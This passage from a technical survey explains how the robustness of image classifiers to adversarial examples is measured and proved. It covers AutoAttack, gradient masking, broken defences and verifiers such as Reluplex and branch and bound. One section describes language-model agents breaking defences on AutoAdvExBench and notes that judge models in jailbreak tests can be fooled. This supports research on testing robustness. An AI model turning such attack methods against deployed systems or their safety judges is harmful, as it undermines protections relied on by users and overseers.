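Szegedy and colleagues' original method was of this kind, as is the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty for leaving the label unchanged. If c is too small, the label does not change, and if c is too large, the change is larger than necessary. The attack therefore has to try several values of c, which takes many steps. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) avoids this by controlling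 the size of the change directly. After each step, its attack shrinks the change if the label is already wrong and enlarges it if not.

One run of a minimum-distance attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every delta. Suppose it finds adversarial examples for four images at distances of 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255. Robust accuracy on those images is then at most 75% at a delta of 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 10/255. PGD would need a separate run for each delta.

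All these attacks use gradients, so the tester must have access to the network's weights. Query-only attacks need just the network's outputs. Square Attack, for example, changes randomly placed square patches of the image, keeps a change if it brings the scores closer to a wrong label, and discards it otherwise. Someone attacking an online service that returns scores could use it. An attacker with even less access can build adversarial examples against a substitute network that may also fool the target.

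Such limited access makes attacks weaker. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had more than 64% accuracy against examples built on other networks, compared with 46% against PGD. Accuracy measured only with limited-access attacks may reflect what a realistic attacker could achieve, but it is a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. Testers who have the weights still run query-only attacks, because these can succeed when a network's gradients are uninformative.

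### AutoAttack

Anyone who tests with PGD has to choose a loss, a step size, a number of steps and a number of restarts, and poor choices make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step of 2δ, large enough to cross the whole ball. At set points, the first after 22% of its budget, it checks its progress. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point found. Auto-PGD also carries over part of each move into the next, but the toy example here ignores this for simplicity. On the toy network, steps of 0.2 and 0.1 both jump over the region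 labelled B. The next halving gives a step of 0.05, which moves the search from 0.5 to 0.55, inside that region.

The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. For logits of 2, 1 and 0.1, the correct label's softmax value is 0.66, so its distance from 1, which governs the size of the gradient, is 0.34. Multiplying the logits by ten reduces this distance to 0.00005 without changing any label, and on more extreme networks computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio:

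$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_y is the correct label's logit, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The DLR loss is −0.53 for the logits above and stays −0.53 when they are all multiplied by ten. It is positive only when the network misclassifies the input.

On 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity changes, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. With cross-entropy, the best standard version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. With the DLR loss, the averages were 50.47% and 48.53%.

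AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss to push inputs toward one wrong label at a time. It also includes Square Attack and FAB, a minimum-distance attack.

| Part | What it searches for | What it uses | Largest budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Any wrong label within delta | Gradients | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Nine wrong labels, one at a time | Gradients | 9 × 100 steps |
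| FAB, targeted | The nearest input with each of nine wrong labels | Gradients | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label within delta | Output scores | 5,000 queries |

On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong label. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they cover nine out of 999.

Combining the four attacks helps because they tend to fail on different networks. A vanishing cross-entropy gradient need not affect the DLR loss, FAB moves toward the decision boundary instead of maximizing a loss, and Square Attack doesn't use gradients. Adding an attack can only tighten the bound, so the main drawback is the extra computing time. Later attacks can reduce this by skipping any image for which an earlier one has found an adversarial example.

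Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 networks the drop was more than 10%. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack still gives lower robust accuracy than PGD on recent networks. Reznik and colleagues compare it with 100-step PGD on four ImageNet networks at a perturbation size of 4/255. Robust accuracy drops from 46.5% under PGD to 42.2% under AutoAttack for ResNet-101, the weakest of the four, and from 63.9% to 62.3% for Swin-L, the strongest. Both attacks rank the four networks in the same order, but PGD overestimates robust accuracy most for the weakest.

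### Current scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry and also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular network. For each entry, it uses the lowest robust accuracy that any valid attack has produced, called the best known robust accuracy. The table gives the highest such figure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 among each year's entries.

| Year of entry | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
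|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set. MeanSparse, in second place, modifies the leader's network. It would rank first on AutoAttack alone, with 75.28%, but an adapted attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

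The leaderboard may be out of date. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's newest model is from 2024, and two papers from 2026 report higher figures on CIFAR-10. Wang replaced the final layer of the leading network with one based on distances between features, and reports that robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer gives unreliable gradients, so Wang attacked substitute networks and tested the resulting images on the real one. The layer also uses averages over the batch of images, so the label of one image can depend on the others. The 76.4% is therefore hard to compare with the leaderboard's figures, because the definition of local robustness assumes a fixed function of a single input.

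Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* for a network trained without adversarial examples. Its internal state starts at random, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. They tested it with a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, which averages the gradient over 20 runs, and they cite RobustBench figures only as context. Until other researchers have attacked the networks behind both results, 73.71% seems the safest figure for the state of the art.

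On ImageNet, the usual delta is 4/255, half as large. The highest score in Bunzel's list is 62.12%, for a version of Swin-L modified with MeanSparse. This model labels 78.80% of unaltered images correctly. The 62.12% may be too high, because adapted attacks have lowered MeanSparse's scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%.

A much larger network that is not in Bunzel's list did better. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for L-infinity changes, using a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. A network can score well and still classify images differently from people. When Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, each network matched people's choices only about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve.

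### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy on unaltered images, but seldom report what an ordinary network would have achieved. Bunzel calculated the difference in accuracy for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The two main comparisons were with the best ordinary model on the same dataset and with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

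| Dataset and delta | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to similar architecture | Mean gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 12.01 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 7.71 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 29.47 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 17.88 points |

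The comparison with similar architectures better estimates how much robust training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs. It is still approximate, because for 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, no published figure existed for the exact architecture and he used a related one. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 13.96 points, but that figure is based on ten models. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because all 30 matches are exact. Some robust models also trained on extra data, which probably hides part of the loss in accuracy.

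The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk for the best robust networks on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust are on average 5.85 points behind the best ordinary model, about half the gap for all 98. But the current leader still mislabels 632 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, while the best ordinary model, at 99.50% accuracy, mislabels 50. Whether robustness is worth the extra errors depends on how likely an attack is, since a user who never faces one gets no benefit from it.

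### Sampling error

A robust accuracy is a share of a finite set of images, and another set would give a slightly different figure. If the images are a random sample of n from the inputs of interest, and a share p of them survive the attack, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm\,1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a network's robust accuracy is 70%, the 95% margin of sampling error is 2.8 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.9 points with 10,000. Testers often use small samples on ImageNet because attacks on large networks are slow. The 62.3% that Reznik and colleagues give for Swin-L comes from 1,000 images, so its margin is 3.0 points. The margin of 0.76 points that Habibi and colleagues give for their 76.63% measures variation among five separately trained networks, not sampling error.

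Comparisons between two networks can be more precise than these margins suggest if both are tested on the same images, because only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. The top two entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are 0.61 points apart, or 61 images out of 10,000, which is less than the margin on either score. But the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if the two networks' results differ on fewer than about 970 images. That seems likely, since the second network is a modified copy of the first.

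Testing on more images does not make up for a weak attack. If an attack misses existing adversarial examples for a tenth of all images, the reported robust accuracy will be about ten percentage points too high, whether the tester uses 1,000 images or 10,000.

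## When a failed search is mistaken for robustness

When an attack misses adversarial examples, the measured robust accuracy is too high, and this has happened often. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

### How an attack misses adversarial examples

Gradient attacks work only when a network's gradients point towards a different label. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses the term gradient masking for cases where the gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. The examples still exist, and an attack that doesn't rely on those gradients can find them.

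Suppose a developer modifies the toy classifier with logits of 1 − 2x and 2x − 1 and a boundary at 0.5, adding a step that rounds the input up to the next multiple of 1/255. This moves the boundary by less than 0.002, so at a delta of 0.1 the input 0.55 still has an adversarial example at 0.46. But the scores are now constant between multiples, so the gradient at 0.55 is zero and PGD starting there never moves.

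*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can spoil gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step has no usable slope, as with rounding, or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients arise when the defence makes random choices each time it runs, so a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, because the slopes of the stages multiply. For example, fifty stages with a slope of 0.5 each give a total slope of about 10⁻¹⁵.

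An attack can also fail when the gradients are sound, because it stops too early or takes steps so large that they skip the region containing adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that gradient attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but cites a case that needed a million. It adds that almost any realistic attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000, so testing with a small step limit shows little about security.

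An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong loss. Suppose a network with ten labels gives the correct one a softmax value of 0.40 at one input in the ball and divides the rest equally among the other nine. At another input, the correct label gets 0.45 and a single rival gets 0.55. Only the second input is an adversarial example, but the cross-entropy loss is 0.92 at the first and 0.80 at the second. An attack that maximised this loss perfectly would therefore choose the first over the second and miss the adversarial example. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such a loss inconsistent.

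Finally, testers may run an attack designed for ordinary networks without adjusting it to the defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Giving the attacker that knowledge is fair because local robustness concerns every input in the ball, however it is found.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues re-tested the nine defenses from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that were claimed, but not proven, to be robust against an attacker who knows the weights. They used each paper's norm and delta. Seven of the nine defenses relied on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

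Each cause has its own remedy. When a step has no useful slope, the attacker uses the real network to compute the output but computes the gradient as if a similar smooth function replaced that step. In the toy classifier, this means treating the rounding as if it left the input unchanged, which restores the original slopes. When a defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws. When a defence uses a long chain of computation, the attacker can search over different variables that bypass the chain.

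| Defence | What it does | Accuracy in the original paper's tests | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Also trains on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from patches | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
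| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones before classifying it | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed random resizing called an attack over more of the random choices "computationally impossible". In the re-evaluation, averaging over a sample of those choices was enough. Another paper had tested its randomised network with only a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step, and fixing a numerical instability, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

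The second row of the table shows that a weak attack can harm training as well as testing. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 30%, below the 47% that the same researchers measured for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which used adversarial training alone. The encoded network was trained on examples from a weak attack and did not withstand a stronger one.

Both defences whose claims held up used adversarial training. One was the network of Mądry and colleagues, and the other kept 15% accuracy at a delta of 0.015, close to the figure originally reported for it.

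### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Researchers responded by adopting adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, the share of defences tested with them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended baseline model.

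The researchers chose thirteen defences that each illustrated a distinct idea, not a random sample, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period was broken. But they published the results for every defence they had initially selected. They also contacted the people behind each defence. One group did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The original tests often reused an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without working out what kind of attack the new defence required. Five of the thirteen cases involved an inconsistent loss. In others, testers attacked a complicated defence as a whole when one or two components determined whether it held. One defence, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, which makes the scores jump after tiny input changes. Its designers intended this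 to deprive attackers of gradients, but a well-chosen attack defeated it, as happened with the other defences.

The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known techniques. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a break that took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, and reports that this was typical. If a defence's designers spent less effort searching for attacks than an outsider would spend in an afternoon, their failure to find one is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

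### Warning signs

Some results are impossible if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues listed five of them, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned these and others into a checklist. Most are impossible because a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can.

| Result | Why it points to a faulty test |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats a many-step attack | The many-step attack has more chances to raise the loss, so it has probably got stuck |
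| A query-only attack beats a gradient attack | An attacker with the weights can also make queries, so the gradients are probably misleading |
| Random noise finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | Those examples exist, and a directed search should find them more easily than chance does |
| A larger delta does not increase the attack's success | The larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one |
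| Accuracy stays above zero at unlimited delta | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Doubling the number of steps increases success | The search had not finished, so the earlier figure was too high |

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a bounded delta is enough to reduce robust accuracy to chance or lower. At an L-infinity delta of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes, at most 10% of images can keep their correct label. A claim of 30% robust accuracy at this delta must therefore be wrong.

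Sometimes the original paper contains evidence that the search failed. The paper on thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy against its gradient attack but 67% against adversarial examples made on a different network. The gradient attack had full access to the defended network, so it should have reduced accuracy at least as much as the examples made on a substitute.

Such results still pass peer review. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) shows that correcting one line of code was enough to break Sabre, a defence published at a major security conference in 2024. Sabre's accuracy was higher under a 100-step attack than under a single-step attack, and its evaluation included no adaptive or query-only attack. The evaluation also reported 30% robust accuracy at a delta of 0.3 for an older, adversarially trained network, when the true figure was above 90%.

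These signs, like attacks, can discredit a result but not confirm it, so a test that shows none of them can still be wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some useless defences to satisfy all of it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had nonetheless begun to treat the five original signs as a conclusive test, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network. Some masked gradients produce none of the five signs.

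More ordinary errors also persist. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many assessments use mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under common conditions, which should help testers avoid badly coded ones.

### CLEVER and the problem of sampled gradients

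CLEVER is a score that tries to avoid dependence on any particular attack by estimating a lower bound on the robust radius. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, give its formula for one rival label:

$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\; R\right)$$

Suppose the top class's logit exceeds a rival's by g(x₀) at the input x₀, and L is the maximum slope of this difference within R, the largest radius considered. If L is exact, no perturbation smaller than min(g(x₀)/L, R) can raise the rival's logit above the top class's. CLEVER estimates L by computing gradients at random points in the ball of radius R around x₀ and statistically extrapolating to the maximum.

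For the toy classifier without rounding, the lead at x = 0.7 is 0.8 and its slope is 4 everywhere, so the score is 0.2, which is the true radius. With rounding, the sampled slopes are almost certain to all be zero, in which case the score equals R. If R is 0.3, the score is 0.3, although the label still changes about 0.2 away from x.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses this counterexample against the score and sums up the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER's theory does not cover a function that jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the function continuous and brings it within the theory. If the ramps take up a millionth of the input range, a thousand random samples of a single input have only about one chance in a thousand of landing on one. Rounding in a computer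 can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network works and can compute gradients as if the rounding were absent, as Athalye and colleagues did. Weng's group tested this on an ImageNet network, using 100 images and L2 changes. The average score against the runner-up label was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with colours reduced to three bits per channel, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Masking did not inflate the scores, and all three were below 0.206, the average size of the changes an attack needed.

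The reply shows that CLEVER can handle masking that the tester has identified. Goodfellow had already allowed for that case, and his objection that CLEVER can fail silently remains. Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER avoids saturation in the final softmax by using logits, but hidden units can saturate too. Even without masking, random sampling can miss the region of the ball where the function is steepest, which makes L too low and the score too high. CLEVER may be useful for comparing similar networks, but a high score does not certify a radius.

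### Language models as testers and as targets

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues introduced AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents can now carry out such attacks. They found 211 suitable papers with public code and could get the code from 46 running, which gave them 51 implementations of defences. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images that differ from the originals by at most a fixed delta, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It succeeds if the network's accuracy falls below half its original value.

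In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these results:

| Agent | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues shows where an earlier agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck. The agent got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a single-step attack on 13 and broke 11. It never reached the point of testing robustness for the other 20 defences, so its failure to break them is not evidence about how robust they are. When gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the correct fix. People also spend much of their time on the code. Athalye and colleagues took five times as long to re-implement the ICLR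 defences as to attack them.

A success in this benchmark does not always show that the published method is broken, since some implementations are simplified or poorly tuned. The models might also have seen published breaks of some of the defences in training. Still, the 37% is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and models newer than Opus 4 would probably score higher. For attacks on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised gradient-based algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

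A failed search is harder to interpret when the target is a language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even robustness to small image changes remains unsolved, and that language models remove much of what made those tests rigorous. There is usually no delta, because any text might draw out a harmful answer. Success depends on a judgement about harm, which testers often leave to another language model that can be fooled. Gradients are less useful because text changes in discrete steps. At the time of the paper, people still found stronger attacks than algorithms did, so an automated search that finds nothing may have missed an attack that a person would find. Providers also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

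Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that newer models are harder to attack, but reply that this may be progress against typical attacks and not against the worst ones. They also grant that the field may have moved from a toy problem to the real one, but they recommend continuing to study some narrow, formally defined problems because progress on those can be measured.

### What a careful failed search supports

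A failed search is stronger evidence of robustness when the search was more likely to find an adversarial example if one existed. Suppose half the images in a test set have an adversarial example within delta. If an attack finds one for 95% of these vulnerable images, about 5% of the images where it fails are still vulnerable. If it finds one for only 20% of the vulnerable images, that figure is about 44%.

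Nobody knows this success rate for a new defence, but testers can gather evidence about it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend trying a new attack on networks known to be weak or deliberately weakened. They also suggest removing the defence's protective components, or fixing its random choices, to check that the attack then succeeds. An attack that fails even on the weakened version is faulty. If it succeeds there but fails on the full defence, the failure is better evidence of robustness, although the restored components may be masking gradients instead of removing adversarial examples.

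Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that if a determined adversary cannot cause errors within the tested norm and delta, this is strong evidence that random disturbances within the same limits will not cause them either. This inference is reasonable because a directed search is normally far better than chance at finding inputs that cause errors.

Repeated failures by independent attackers are better evidence of robustness than one evaluation by a defence's designers. By that standard, the evidence for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is good, since many capable people have tried stronger attacks over the years and lowered its robust accuracy by only about two percentage points. Its true robust accuracy could still be much lower, because no proof rules that out.

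## Proving local robustness

Even a careful search that finds no adversarial example does not prove that none exists. A verifier can determine whether one exists for a single input and delta, and a proof that none exists holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented. But a proof usually takes far more computation than an attack, so researchers can prove robustness for fewer networks, mostly smaller ones.

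### Proof by exhausting the counterexamples

To prove a property, Katz and colleagues negate it and ask a solver for an input that satisfies the negation. For local robustness at x₀, the solver has to find an x for which

$$\|x - x_0\| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \bigvee_{\ell \neq N(x_0)} N(x) = \ell$$

The large symbol means "at least one of the following holds", so the second condition requires the network to give x a different label from x₀. Any x that meets both conditions is an adversarial example. If the solver finds one, it reports "satisfiable". If it proves that none exists, it reports "unsatisfiable", or "unsat", and the network is δ-locally-robust at x₀. The method requires a norm that linear constraints and ReLUs can express, such as L-infinity or L1.

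A network with two inputs and two ReLU nodes shows what the solver has to do. Its output is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

and it gives label B if f exceeds 1.3 and label A otherwise. At the reference input (0.5, 0.5), f is 1 + 0 = 1, so the label is A. For a given delta in L-infinity, each input can lie anywhere from 0.5 − δ to 0.5 + δ, and the negated query asks whether f exceeds 1.3 anywhere in that square.

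If it were known in advance which ReLUs were active, f would be a linear function, and its maximum under linear constraints could be found by linear programming, a routine calculation. Without that information, the solver can try each combination of active and inactive ReLUs in turn. Two ReLUs have four combinations, but each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

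### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that verifying such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A solver can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

The checking half of the proof is simple, because a single linear program can confirm that a counterexample exists once we know which ReLUs are active at it. The other half turns 3-SAT, a notoriously hard logic problem, into a question about a network. The problem is to decide, for a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", whether some choice of true and false makes all of them hold.

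Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One ReLU can then test the clause above:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big)$$

This equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more ReLUs per variable penalise values between true and false, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A network can compute a score of 1 minus all these penalties, and give label B if the score reaches 1 and label A otherwise. It gives label A at the point where every input is 0.5. Within an L-infinity distance of 0.5 from that point, the label changes to B only at an input that solves the puzzle. Anyone who could always decide local robustness quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

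NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many instances are much easier. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. In July 2026, four tools solved all 100 within the time limits.

### How Reluplex avoided most case splits

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, postpones the case splits. It first solves only the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU constraints. It then derives lower and upper limits on each node's input from the linear equations, and these limits often show that a ReLU can be in only one state.

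In the two-input network with a delta of 0.12, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.76 and 1.24, so the first ReLU is always active. The second ReLU's input, x₁ − x₂, lies between −0.24 and 0.24, so this ReLU may be active or inactive. This leaves two cases instead of four. The first node is called stable and the second unstable. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, the computation needed to decide every case grows exponentially with the number of unstable nodes. A small ball makes more nodes stable, which is one reason local robustness is easier to prove than a property of a large region.

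Reluplex handled networks about ten times as large as earlier solvers could, but these networks still had only several hundred nodes. Katz and colleagues tested the hybrid definition at five ACAS Xu points, and the table gives the outcome for each point and the seconds taken on one machine.

| Point | Epsilon 0.01 | Epsilon 0.02 | Epsilon 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuted, 5 | Refuted, 7,548 | Proved, 38,161 |
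| 2 | Proved, 1,272 | Proved, 989 | Proved, 747 |
| 3 | Proved, 460 | Proved, 480 | Proved, 400 |
| 4 | Refuted, 17 | Proved, 774 | Proved, 512 |
| 5 | Proved, 1,479 | Proved, 1,115 | Proved, 934 |

At point 1, the largest score change within the ball is between 0.02 and 0.03. The two queries closest to that value were by far the slowest in the table. This is plausible, since the solver can rule out few cases early when a property barely holds or barely fails.

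Five machines working in parallel cut the longest proof from 10.6 hours to 2.5. They sped up the slow refutation at an epsilon of 0.02 more than fivefold, from 7,548 seconds to 785. A refutation needs only one counterexample, so the job can stop as soon as any machine finds one, whereas a proof is complete only when every machine has finished.

### Bounds that need no case splits

Bounding the output without considering any cases takes less computation. Interval arithmetic does this one node at a time. In the two-input network, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + 2δ and x₁ − x₂ is at most 2δ, so the output is at most 1 + 4δ. This stays within 1.3 if δ is at most 0.075.

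This limit is too loose because no input can reach it. The first ReLU is largest when x₂ is at its highest and the second when x₂ is at its lowest, but interval arithmetic does not account for both nodes receiving the same x₂.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of such connections by bounding each node with a linear function of the inputs instead of a fixed number. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

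$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

For the second ReLU, l is −2δ and u is 2δ, so the right-hand side is (x₁ − x₂)/2 + δ. The first ReLU is active throughout the square for any delta up to 0.5, so it equals x₁ + x₂. Adding the two gives

$$f(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; 1.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + \delta \;\le\; 1 + 3\delta$$

Part of x₂ has now cancelled out, and the proof reaches a delta of 0.1.

In a deep network, the verifier starts from the gap between two output scores and works backwards. It replaces each layer's nodes with linear bounds in terms of the layer before, until it has a linear function of the pixels, whose maximum over an L-infinity ball is easy to calculate. Where a node enters with a negative weight, the verifier uses a line below the ReLU instead of above it, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. α-CROWN chooses these slopes by gradient ascent to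 make the final bound as tight as possible.

Both kinds of bound are sound, because they never understate the maximum of f, but incomplete, because they can be too loose to prove that a robust network is robust. At a delta of 0.12, the network is robust, but the linear bound is 1.36, which exceeds 1.3, so the right conclusion from the bound is "unknown". Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that incomplete verifiers generally fail more often as networks get deeper and balls get larger.

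### Branch and bound

Branch and bound uses quickly computed bounds and splits into cases only where those bounds fail to prove robustness. For the two-input network, one split on the second ReLU is enough. f equals 2x₁ when that ReLU is active and x₁ + x₂ when it is inactive. Both are at most 1 + 2δ, so the network is robust for every δ up to 0.15. Attacks succeed just beyond that. For example, at δ = 0.151, the input (0.651, 0.651) gives f = 1.302 and label B. The robust radius is therefore exactly 0.15.

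| Method | Result for the two-input network |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Proved up to 0.075 |
| Linear bounds | Proved up to 0.1 |
| Linear bounds with one split | Proved up to 0.15 |
| Attack | Succeeds at every delta above 0.15 |

For larger networks, the procedure repeats three steps until no cases are left or time runs out.

1. Bound the output for the current case. If the bound rules out a wrong label, discard the case.
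2. Otherwise, run the network on the input at which the bound is highest. If the label is wrong there, report a counterexample and stop.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU, split the case into one in which it is active and one in which it is inactive, and add both to the list.

With a delta of 0.12, the linear bound is highest at (0.62, 0.62), but the network's output there is 1.24, so the procedure splits and then proves both halves. With a delta of 0.16, the bound is highest at (0.66, 0.66), where the output is 1.32, so the procedure finds a counterexample without splitting. The procedure is complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic, because the remaining problem is linear once every unstable ReLU has a fixed state.

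The verifier α,β-CROWN refines this procedure in several ways. Its β-CROWN part uses each split as a constraint when computing bounds, such as x₁ ≥ x₂ for the active half of the example. Other parts add inequalities that tighten the bounds further, and graphics processors speed up the calculation. For some smaller networks, the verifier switches to mixed-integer programming, which represents the state of each unstable ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1. Verifiers can also split the range of an input instead of splitting on a ReLU. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

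Even with these methods, checking a whole test set can take many hours, because most verifiers treat each image separately. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen group images for which the network performs similar computations and verify each group jointly from an intermediate layer onwards. If the joint proof fails, their program separates out one suspect image and continues with the rest. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, joint verification cut the average total time from 13 hours to 5.

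### What verifiers can solve

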